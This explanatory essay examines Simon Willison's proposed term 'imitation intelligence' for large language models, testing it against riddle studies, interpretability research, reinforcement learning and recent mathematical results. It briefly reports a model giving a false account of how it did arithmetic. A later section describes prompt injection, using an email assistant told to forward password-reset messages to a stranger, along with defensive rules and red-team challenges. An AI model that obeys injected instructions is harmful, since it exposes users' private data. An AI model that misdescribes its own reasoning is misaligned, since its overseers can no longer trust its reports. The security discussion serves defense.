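# "Imitation intelligence": Simon Willison's alternative name for AI

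## What Willison proposed and what he meant by imitation

"Imitation intelligence" is the name that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in May 2024 for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. He thought it described them better than "artificial intelligence" because, in his view, they imitate their training data. Willison co-created the web framework Django in 2004 and created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, in 2017 (Willison, 2022, *Nominee for 2022 Python Software Foundation Board Election*). He has written a blog since 2002, and his biography there lists LLMs and AI security among the blog's subjects.

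### How a large language model produces text

An LLM is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. Software then picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating these steps produces a whole essay, one token at a time.

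The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model a passage, compare its prediction at each point with the actual next token, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, if the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the penalty is about 1.39 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.11. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous quantity of text.

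That text is the training data, and companies seldom disclose it. Meta did for its first Llama model, released in February 2023, which Willison (2024) used as an example in *Imitation Intelligence, my keynote for PyCon US 2024*. The model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. About four fifths came from crawls of the web, and the rest from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and two sites that programmers use, GitHub and StackExchange. Willison put the total at 4.5 terabytes and said he had that much disk space lying around his house.

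A chatbot runs on the same mechanism. The software gives the model text laid out like a screenplay, with the user's line filled in and the assistant's line left blank, and the model continues it. Willison mentioned a bug that shows this. If nothing stops the model in time, it also writes the user's next line.

### How the phrase arose

Four months before the talk, Willison defended the term "AI". In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (7 January 2024), he wrote that people need an agreed term for this technology, that "AI" was good enough, and that objecting to it did not help the discussion. He agreed with objectors that LLMs are not intelligent in the way humans are, and that "spicy autocomplete" is a pretty good analogy for how many of these systems work. He had been using "LLMs" or "generative AI" in headlines because he worried that "AI" would make readers think of Data from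 *Star Trek*, and he said he would stop doing so. For readers who still associated the term with films, he suggested adding that ChatGPT is "not AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches or exceeds a human).

The post angered people who had spent time arguing against the word. Two days later Willison, in *What I should have said about the term Artificial Intelligence* (2024), apologized for having been "rude and unfair". He stood by his decision, which he now described as giving in to the "larger cultural momentum", but said that everyone should choose for themselves.

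Willison gave an invited keynote titled "Imitation intelligence" on the Saturday morning of PyCon US 2024, a Python conference in Pittsburgh (Willison, *Weeknotes*, 2024). The dates in an attendee's *pycon 2024 trip report* (2024) put it on 18 May. Willison told the audience that he did not want to talk about artificial intelligence because the term had mostly become a distraction, and showed a slide with the words crossed out and "Imitation intelligence" in their place. He published an annotated transcript on 14 July. In September he restated the idea on a podcast, probably in its clearest form, saying that everything the models do is "effectively imitating something that they saw in their training data" (Willison, *Notes from my appearance on the Software Misadventures Podcast*, 2024).

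His last known use of the phrase was on the podcast. By August 2025 Willison (2025) had a new comparison, an LLM as a "lossy encyclopedia", which he added to what he called a collection of questionable analogies. He was still writing "AI" in November 2026.

The May proposal only partly contradicts the January one. In January Willison was writing about the name of the whole field, including computer vision, while in May he restricted the new name to LLMs. Someone can call the field AI and still want a more exact term for one of its products. Willison kept using "AI" in the May talk, which had a section on "personal AI ethics" and an on-screen counter that went up whenever he said "AI". He did change his mind about whether the question of what intelligence really is was worth pressing. In January he treated it as a distraction from concrete problems, but in May he told a conference audience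 that LLMs "are not intelligent entities".

### The argument in five steps

Willison was giving a talk and never numbered his reasons. Set in order, they come to this:

1. The term "AI" is vague and calls up science fiction.
2. LLMs only predict the next token.
3. What they produce imitates their training data.
4. So they do not plan, do not solve puzzles, and are not intelligent entities.
5. A name that makes this plain gives users a better mental model.

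On the podcast, he explained that imitation gives users a mental model for judging whether AI can do a given task. They can ask whether the training data covers how to do it. If it does, the model can probably help, but the data does not contain, for example, a novel cure for cancer.

Willison did not intend the name as a put-down. He said that a close enough imitation of intelligence does "really useful and interesting things", that he had used the models daily for about two years, and that he rejected the view that they are toys. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, covered the talk under the headline "Imitation, not artificial, intelligence". In a comment below the article, *Consider the web in 1994*, geofft (2024) reminded another reader that the talk was quite positive about AI overall.

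### The complaint about "AI"

The term "AI" is vague. Willison's example was that it can mean someone solved a problem by running an algorithm. US law defines it almost as broadly, as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Both a spam filter and ChatGPT meet that definition. The complaint has continued since 2024. Hackaday's *But Just What Is This ‘Artificial Intelligence’?* (June 2026) complained that products once sold as "smart" are now sold as AI. Kyle Kingsbury, in *the future of everything is lies*, finds the term "over-broad" and tries to write "ML", for machine learning, instead.

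The association with science fiction is harder to measure, but Willison gave a plausible account of it in January. LLMs hold conversations and show knowledge of many subjects, so at first they look like the machines in films, and that impression fades only with use. He thought it did real harm when it led people to use the systems to make decisions about other people's lives. In a quotation Willison posted in 2023, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang blamed the name itself, saying that a different phrase in the 1950s might have prevented a lot of confusion.

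The programmer Glyph Lefkowitz took the complaint further in a comment that Willison added to his January post. Lefkowitz argued that marketers and executives use "AI" precisely because laypeople misunderstand it, with investors expecting enormous profits and users expecting the product to solve their problems. If he is right, a better word would not fix the vagueness, because the people with the most influence over the word benefit from it. But Lefkowitz also thought that much of the deception was unintentional. When the public, the press and every competitor say "AI", a company that insists on "LLM" makes its own work harder for little gain. Willison said this matched his own experience, and it is a large part of why he gave in.

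His other reasons for keeping "AI" were that the term has a long history and is widely known. The computer scientist John McCarthy and three colleagues used it in a proposal, dated 2 September 1955, for a research workshop at Dartmouth College the following summer. Laboratories and a journal adopted it in later decades. Willison wrote that most people, though familiar with "AI", did not know what "LLM" meant, and that he had to define it at the top of every article.

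The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that any feature of intelligence can be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Willison did not remark on the connection to his later phrase, but simulating is close to imitating. The founders expected to simulate intelligence by writing exact descriptions of thinking, whereas LLMs learn from examples. Still, the name "artificial intelligence" never implied more than a simulation. The founders also expected a significant advance from one summer's work, which Willison called possibly the most over-optimistic software estimate of all time. Grand expectations of thinking machines were older still, since by his rough count in January science fiction had been showing omniscient AIs for about 150 years.

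At the end of September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change in the opposite direction from Willison's. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House objected to the old name because it implies the tools merely copy human thinking. Willison had feared that the old name would lead people to expect too much. Given these opposite objections, it is fair to call the term vague.

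Later events also support the position Willison took in January. The order left the legal definition unchanged, so "Super Intelligence" covers exactly what "AI" covered. In December, Giella found both terms side by side on agency web pages, and California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". In *All recent content*, a listing of his blog posts, Willison called the order "asinine" and described its effect on a Census Bureau survey of businesses. From 19 October, the survey's question about whether a firm used "Super Intelligence or SI" needed a note in parentheses that this was formerly "Artificial Intelligence or AI". When people already have a word for something, a new name has to be explained with the old one, and "imitation intelligence" would have needed the same note.

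The complaint that "AI" is vague is valid, but it is a weak reason for choosing "imitation intelligence" instead. "LLM" fixes the vagueness without claiming anything about imitation. Its one drawback is that readers may not know the term, and they were even less likely to know a phrase Willison had just made up. Unlike "LLM", "imitation" also lowers expectations, and whether that is deserved depends on the rest of the argument.

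### From prediction to "not intelligent"

The weak step in Willison's argument is the conclusion that "they do not plan". Token prediction describes what LLMs output, and imitation describes where the patterns in that output came from. Neither explains how the model makes its predictions. If a text contains "37 × 48 =", a model can predict the next tokens correctly because it memorized the product or because it learned a procedure for multiplying, and training penalizes a wrong guess equally in both cases. The conclusion that LLMs do not plan or solve puzzles requires a further premise, either that nothing trained on prediction could learn such procedures or that a procedure learned from examples does not count as real planning or puzzle-solving. Willison argued for neither premise. His evidence was a single failure, in which a model gave the stock answer to an altered riddle about a surgeon.

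To support the phrase "not intelligent entities," Willison would also need a definition of intelligence. He doesn't offer one in the talk, and in January he had given a good reason for not looking for one.

Part of the trouble is that "imitation" can mean at least four different things. It can describe the training objective. Developers score the model on how closely its predictions match what a human author wrote next, as with "Paris" above, so in that sense every LLM is an imitator by construction. The premise about next-token prediction involves imitation only in this sense.

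Imitation can also mean copying content, as when a model asked for the opening of the Gettysburg Address prints Lincoln's words. Or it can mean reproducing a method. One example from Willison's talk is the counter that went up whenever he said "AI". ChatGPT wrote it in three prompts and six minutes, using a speech-recognition library, an audio library and a toolkit for drawing windows. Probably no one had published that program before, though each technique in it was ordinary. In February, Willison (2024) posted a similar distinction from the AI researcher François Chollet, who said that LLMs work "via memorization and interpolation", where interpolation means filling in between known examples.

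The claim that *everything* LLMs produce imitates their training data is plainly false if "imitates" means copying content, as the counter shows, but defensible if it means reproducing methods. The advice about mental models also depends on the second meaning, since the user is supposed to ask whether the data has shown the model *how* to do something.

Imitation can also mean mere semblance, as in "imitation leather". An actor playing a surgeon may hold the scalpel correctly but still be unable to operate. The conclusion that LLMs do not plan and are not intelligent requires this sense. It does not follow from the models' reproducing methods, because a pupil who learns long division by copying the teacher's steps does end up dividing. The phrase "imitation intelligence" makes it very easy to slip from one sense to the other, so a listener who accepts that the models learned by imitation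 is already inclined to accept that the result is fake. Whether it is fake depends on what the models can do with problems that were not in their training data, and on what researchers find when they look inside them.

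## Whether language models only imitate their training data

Willison's only evidence that LLMs do not solve puzzles was one model's answer to a prompt by Riley Goodside, an engineer known for finding odd behavior in language models. In the prompt, an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Goodside asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, how this was possible, and it answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

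### The surgeon riddle

The prompt alters an old riddle. In the original, a boy and his father are in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is "my son". The surgeon is his mother, which people miss if they assume surgeons are men. Willison said the model had seen thousands of versions of the riddle and "can't get out of that lane".

He is very likely right about the cause. In the training text, a surgeon, a boy and a refusal to operate nearly always led to the answer "mother", so each of those cues makes "mother" more probable. The word "father" should make it less probable, but the original riddle also mentions a father, so in training that word did not indicate a different answer. Only "emphatically male" does, and that phrase is rare, whereas training repeatedly reinforced the usual answer.

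GPT-4o therefore imitated its training data in the sense of copying content, because it gave a memorized answer to a question that Goodside had not asked. One prompt is enough to show that this happens, but not how often, even for this riddle, since the software picks among likely tokens and may pick differently next time. Nor can one prompt support Willison's conclusion that the models "really are just imitating what they've seen before", because people make similar slips even though they can read. When the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people in 1981 how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah.

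Researchers have since tested altered puzzles more systematically. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, a July 2025 study from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave several commercial models puzzles and medical ethics cases with small changes. Some models still called the surgeon the boy's mother after the researchers had stated that the surgeon was his father. The researchers also changed a familiar dilemma about religious parents who refuse a blood transfusion for their child. In their version the parents had already consented, but many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

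The best numbers come from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the plain answer became the right one. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered all 60 questions, original and altered, ten times each. A hundred adults answered six questions each.

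| | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models had answered as if there were a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether memorization caused these errors, by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced as many as 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This strongly supports Willison's explanation.

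It is much weaker evidence that models do nothing else. A program that could only copy stored answers would fail nearly every altered riddle, but these models solved half. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time over both kinds, so it must have solved roughly four fifths or more of the altered ones, about the human rate. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human participants mostly had no memorized answer to mislead them. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, and had to drop only eight for that reason. The models also had to give an answer and a one-sentence explanation with their "thinking" modes off. The study therefore measured what they do without working through the question first, which is how GPT-4o answered Goodside but not how people use the strongest models now.

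### How much a model can copy

Willison followed the riddle with a table of the first Llama model's training data. The figures below are from the original paper, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023).

| Source | Share of training | Size on disk |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl (web pages) | 67% | 3.3 TB |
| C4 (web pages, filtered differently) | 15% | 783 GB |
| GitHub (code) | 4.5% | 328 GB |
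| Wikipedia | 4.5% | 83 GB |
| Books | 4.5% | 85 GB |
| Scientific papers | 2.5% | 92 GB |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2% | 78 GB |

The text of Willison's slide lists CommonCrawl as 33 TB, but he gave the total as 4.5 TB, so the 33 must be missing a decimal point. The sizes in the paper add up to about 4.75 TB, so his total was nearly right.

The largest Llama model has 65.2 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they take up about 130 GB, roughly a thirty-sixth the size of the training text, so the model can't store all of that text word for word. It can store passages that come up very often, but for the rest it has to rely on general patterns that help it predict many different passages. Touvron and colleagues removed duplicate lines from CommonCrawl and used most of the text only once in training, but a model still sees a famous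 riddle many times, because people retell it in different words on thousands of pages. The surgeon riddle is therefore the kind of text a model is most likely to have memorized, which makes it a poor guide to how the model handles other text.

### Planning a rhyme

Willison also said that the models do not plan, because they only predict the next token. Here "imitation" has to mean only the appearance of planning. Ten months after his talk, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested the claim directly. Willison (2025) linked to the paper on his blog the day it was published.

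Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to complete a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

To find out, they trained a second, more readable network to stand in for parts of the model. Each unit in this network, which they call a feature, tends to be active for one recognizable concept, such as the word "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

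A feature can be active without the model using it, so the researchers intervened in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words in the middle to fit. When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the line was likely to end in "green". The same injection at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For example, the second line of a couplet about moonlight had ended in "night", but after the injection it ended with "the path of a lone white rabbit".

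This refutes "they do not plan" as a general statement about LLMs. The model settled on an ending and chose earlier words to reach it, and it is hard to say what else planning would require.

Planning a rhyme in advance is also consistent with next-token training. Human poets usually have the rhyme in mind early, so a model that can guess the end of a line will better predict the middle. Training models to imitate people who plan therefore favors models that learn to plan.

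It is unclear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined, and their methods gave a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Results for other models are mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied the open Qwen-3 models and counted something as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes both that word and the words that prepare for it. The 14-billion-parameter model met this standard on short sentences. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it wrote "an" because features for "accountant" were already active, and it did worse when they switched those features off. The smallest models always wrote "a". In couplets, though, even the large Qwen models seldom planned far ahead.

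*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can predict the upcoming rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and that they do this better for larger models. This is weaker evidence of planning, since information can be present without the model using it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tested whether an open model uses such information by replacing its whole internal state at the line break with the state from a poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap. Jacopin reads this as a limit on where the Claude result applies. That seems right, since some models sometimes plan a line of verse while others apparently improvise.

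Lindsey and colleagues also looked at how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model's explanation was the textbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. That explanation was false and an imitation in Willison's sense, but the model did calculate the sum, using a method unlike the one people usually write down.

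### Training on success

In November 2024, Willison (2024) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reply to a suggestion to ask an AI how to run the government. Karpathy said that this means asking "some mashup spirit of its average data labeler". AI companies pay data labelers to write or judge example answers. After training a model on web text, developers train it further on these examples so that it answers questions as the labelers would. Karpathy described this as training "basically by imitation", which is accurate if "imitation" refers to the training objective.

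Companies were by then adding a stage that works differently, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024, and Willison's next blog post after his podcast notes was about it. The training goes roughly like this:

1. Developers collect tasks that a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests.
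2. The model writes several attempts at a task, usually with a long stretch of working before each answer.
3. The program gives each attempt a reward, 1 if the result is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more probable and those in the worse attempts less probable.
5. The process repeats over a great many tasks.

In a common version of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the adjustment depends on an attempt's reward minus the average for its group of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. Ordinary training scores the model on how well it predicted the token that a human wrote. RLVR doesn't compare the model's output with human text, so a strange solution that no person would write earns the same reward as a textbook one if it passes the check.

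By the end of 2025, Karpathy was describing models that "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into steps and going back when one fails. In *2025*, his review of that year, Willison (2025) called this description his favorite explanation of RLVR. He also wrote that reasoning models with tools "can plan out multi-step tasks" and update their plans as they go, the opposite of what he had told PyCon. According to Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic spent most of 2025 applying RLVR to code.

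RLVR weakens the premise that LLMs only predict the next token. They still produce text one token at a time, but a model trained this way is no longer just predicting what a person would have written. RLVR still depends on the earlier imitation, though. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the average is 0, every adjustment is 0, and the model learns nothing from the task. The model has to succeed occasionally before RLVR can help, and at first those successes come from what it learned from human text. The method also needs a reliable automatic check, which exists for a proof or a program but not for advice on running a government.

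### Whether anything new comes out

On the podcast in September 2024, Willison said that a model is "not gonna come up with a novel cure for cancer just out of nothing", because the training data does not contain one. This is his most testable claim about imitation, if it is read as a prediction about novelty.

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik had taken a similar view in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023). They argued that language models are a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, which passes on what people already know. Children also learn by imitation, but they can discover new things by acting on the world and seeing what happens. In one test, people and models had to choose something to draw a circle with when no compass was available. The options included a ruler, which is the most like a compass, and a teapot, which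 works because its base is round. Children did well at finding such uses, and the models did less well. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to do what a small child can.

The study dates from before RLVR was common, and its full title says that models cannot do these things "(Yet)". RLVR supplies a narrow version of what the study argued was missing, because it trains the model on whether its attempts worked. The study's argument was about learning from text and images alone, so later successes do not refute it, but companies no longer train their strongest models on these alone.

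Those successes came quickly in mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without any tools. Willison pointed out that the problems were written for the competition, so there was "no chance" that they were in the training data. For a challenge called First Proof in February 2026, mathematicians chose ten research questions unlikely to have appeared in training data. AI models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The next month Willison (2026) quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had spent several weeks on an open problem that Claude Opus 4.6 then solved. Knuth called the result a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

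In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than n, as n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as n grows. Mathematicians widely believed that a square grid was about the best arrangement. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Hacker News discussion *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, the proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for infinitely many n and a fixed δ above zero. Any such δ, however small, contradicts the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

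By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that move the points of a space according to polynomial formulas. It says that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. His second point matters here because it counts against the explanation that a fast computer just tried everything.

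Neither result can have been copied from the training data, because no one had found a disproof before. The results therefore contradict any reading of Willison's remark that says models can't produce important new knowledge. It is less clear how often they produce it. When OpenAI published ten more mathematical results that each cost under $2,000, Willison (2026) observed that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. Failed attempts don't make the successful proofs any less new, but their number matters for judging how reliable the models are.

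Defenders of "imitation" can reply that the models learned their techniques from papers and textbooks, and that only the combinations are new. This may well be true, and Willison's claim is defensible if "imitation" means reproducing methods. But mathematicians also learn their techniques from papers and textbooks, and most of their new theorems combine methods that other people invented. If that counts as imitation, the word covers nearly all expert work and no longer separates models from experts. To keep the distinction, a defender would have to identify some kind of originality that human experts commonly show and models never do. Inventing a new field might qualify, but very few human experts have done that either.

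Language models still differ from experts. They have disproved a conjecture of Erdős, but they have also mistaken a boy's father for his mother, which few people capable of the disproof would do. Imitation explains the mistake well but hardly explains the disproof.

None of this is a cure for cancer, and Willison's example may hold up longer than the reason he gave for it. A mathematician or a program can check a proof without running an experiment, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from each one. Testing a drug takes years, because someone has to give it to cells, then to animals and then to patients. Without access to such experiments, a model or a human chemist would indeed be working "out of nothing".

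## The practical advice and how well it has lasted

Willison said on the podcast that a model can probably help with a task if its training data covers how to do it. This rule of thumb is easy to try on real tasks.

By this rule, a model will probably succeed at reading a CSV file (a table stored as plain text) in Python, since many tutorials explain how. On the morning of his keynote, Willison gave that task to Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run offline on his phone. Its answer was mostly correct, with one slightly misleading comment. A model will probably fail on a question about a company's private documentation, which its training data almost certainly doesn't include.

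The rule was already wrong in some cases in 2024. Textbooks explain multiplication at length, yet Willison told the PyCon audience that LLMs "can't do maths". The surgeon riddle was a stronger counterexample, since the model failed precisely because its training data covered the riddle so well. Coverage in the training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will do a task reliably. The rule was safer for ruling tasks out, at least until models began disproving old conjectures.

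### Getting useful answers

In the keynote, Willison recommended supplying the relevant text when a model lacks knowledge. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the documentation for the subject of the user's question, pastes what it finds into the prompt, and asks the model to answer from that. Willison said models are "fantastic at" answering questions about text they have just received, but warned that turning a quick prototype into a finished product can take months.

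The remedy for poor arithmetic was tool calling. The prompt lists tools the model can use, such as a Wikipedia search and a calculator. If the user asks for 352 times the population of France, the model writes a request for a search and stops. The surrounding program runs the search and adds the result, 68.4 million, to the text. The model then writes a request for the calculator, and the program returns 24,076,800,000. A basic version takes about 100 lines of Python.

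Willison also always asks for several options, because a single answer may be useless, while three or four teach him more and probably include one that fits. He expects to go back and forth, since models "very rarely give you the right answer first time". He thought models were more useful for code than for prose, partly because a made-up function name causes an error as soon as the program runs.

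Extracted data needs checking by hand. Willison had a model turn the Python Software Foundation's board resolutions into a table of countries, amounts and votes. He wouldn't have bothered to type in the 40 or so entries himself, so a tool that got him 90% of the way was worth having. He thought journalists were well placed to use such tools, because they already have to verify what unreliable sources tell them.

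The "AI" counter shows most of these habits. Willison told ChatGPT that he was a Python programmer with a Mac and asked for his options. The third was Vosk, a speech-recognition library he had never heard of. Its sample code worked on a recording, so in his second prompt he asked for live listening. The new program ran but counted nothing, because it looked for "AI" in capitals and Vosk produced lower-case text. Willison fixed that himself, then used a third prompt to put the count in a floating window. The prototype took six minutes, and polishing it took about 20 more.

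The other example needed more correction. Willison had a file of line segments that traced the edge of Adirondack Park in New York State, and he wanted one closed shape. He uploaded it to Code Interpreter, a ChatGPT mode that writes and runs Python, and got a triangle. He told ChatGPT that it didn't look right and asked it to check that it had all the lines. The next version had a correct eastern edge and a scribble across the rest. He then uploaded a screenshot, which may not have helped, and suggested sorting the segments first. Joining segments in the wrong order draws lines back and forth across the park. This time the outline was exact, about three and a half minutes after he started.

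Both errors were obvious at a glance, and Willison knew enough to suggest or make the fix. In September 2024, however, he admitted misdiagnosing a problem that he had found by running the code. After a test failed, he reported a bug to GitHub, then found that Claude had written the test with the wrong code for SQLite, a database he knows extremely well.

### The weird intern

On the podcast Willison also called an LLM his "weird intern", one that has memorized the documentation for every programming language, is a wild conspiracy theorist, and always believes it is right. The user can send work back without feeling guilty, and Willison found that the prompt "Do better" produces better code. He still called LLMs "weirdly confident interns" in 2025.

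A user who thinks of the AI as an intern hands over the task and checks the result, instead of asking what was in the training data, as the word "imitation" encourages. That question is hard to answer because companies seldom disclose the data. Trying the task seems better to me than guessing about the data, because it usually takes only a few minutes.

 

The effect of "do better" is also hard to explain under the imitation view, because a two-word complaint shouldn't improve an answer that was just the closest match in the training data. One explanation could be that the data includes many examples of people revising their work after criticism. If so, a model's first answer can still be well below its best, and knowing what the data covers won't tell users which one they got. The intern comparison is flawed too, because a real intern remembers a correction the following week, while a model's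 parameters don't change during a conversation.

### Rules of conduct and the 90% teacher

Willison gave three rules for using LLMs responsibly. The first was not to publish slop, meaning unwanted AI-generated content that nobody has reviewed, which he compared to spam. The second was never to commit code to a project's permanent record unless he could explain it to someone else. The third was to share his prompts, because LLMs are hard to use and other people can learn from seeing how he prompted them. Sharing also eased his feeling that using a model was cheating. If he explained how he had done something, he felt it was at most "open book cheating".

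Models can help with the second rule by explaining code in an unfamiliar language. Willison guessed that these explanations are about 90% correct. He said he'd had teachers who didn't know everything, and that expecting errors "helps engage more of your brain".

Some readers of LWN's report on the talk disagreed. In LWN's *Comments on "Imitation, not artificial, intelligence"* (2024), passcod wrote that a teacher who was wrong 10% of the time would be fired. This reader had been reteaching core concepts of the Rust programming language to beginners who had learned from LLMs, and worried that they weren't learning to look things up or puzzle out problems. Another reader, cpitrat, replied that Socrates had similar worries about writing, and that people can regain a lost skill with practice if they need it. A third, farnz, answered that this can be very slow, and gave the example of France,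 which let its training of nuclear engineers lapse and is now finding that much of what its retiring engineers know was never written down.

The objection is strongest for beginners. If nine explanations in ten are right and the errors are independent, someone who asks ten questions has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a beginner can't tell which one it is. Willison has the same problem when he sometimes asks a model to find dodgy clauses in terms of service, which he calls a terrible idea because he lacks the legal knowledge to judge the answer. However, the reader DanilaBerezin pointed out that many programming tutorials are outdated or misleading too. Many beginners don't have access to a good teacher, so their alternative to an LLM is one of those tutorials.

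Expecting errors may also not be enough to keep people alert. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid developers using software that asked their permission before acting. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was promoting an automatic check that would have blocked 89% of those commands. Willison still found the result believable, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention.

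### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

Willison advised developers to keep untrusted text completely separate from tools and private data. This rule guards against prompt injection, his 2022 name for an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in the text an application processes. In his keynote example, a personal AI assistant with access to someone's email receives a message telling it to forward password-reset emails to a stranger. The model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's message as a single piece of text, and in 2024 nobody knew how to make it reliably follow only the owner's instructions.

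Willison wasn't satisfied with filters that stopped 99% of attacks, because attackers keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting through. He later made the rule more precise in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. The danger comes from combining private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, and removing any one of them prevents data theft.

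Defenses improved a lot in 2026. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned that summer, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newer models in Claude Code, its programming tool. Even if those attempts were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, and real attackers adapt. Willison said in August that he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation.

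*Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security organization, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". But by November, according to *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (Rachitsky, 2026), Willison thought it might be solved, which he had previously thought impossible. Where a leak would do irreversible harm, his old rule is still the safer choice, because separation works even if an attacker fools the model.

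### Which advice needs the imitation premise

Only the training-data rule depends on the idea that LLMs imitate. Supplying the relevant text would be good advice even with a brilliant human expert, who can't answer questions about documents they haven't seen. Asking for options, iterating, running code, checking extracted data and insisting on code one can explain would make sense with any model that makes mistakes. The rules about slop and sharing prompts are about being considerate to other people, and would apply even if models never made mistakes. The security rule exists because applications mix instructions with other text.

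Someone could therefore reject the phrase "imitation intelligence" and keep nearly all of Willison's advice. For the same reason, even if the advice works well, that isn't evidence that the phrase is apt.

### Willison's reports from 2026

Willison dates a major change to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI released GPT-5.1. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) said that coding agents, which write, run and revise code, had made frequent mistakes until these models made them dependable enough for everyday work. Before then, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Opus 4.5, the first result was generally right, the opposite of what he had told his PyCon audience to expect 18 months earlier.

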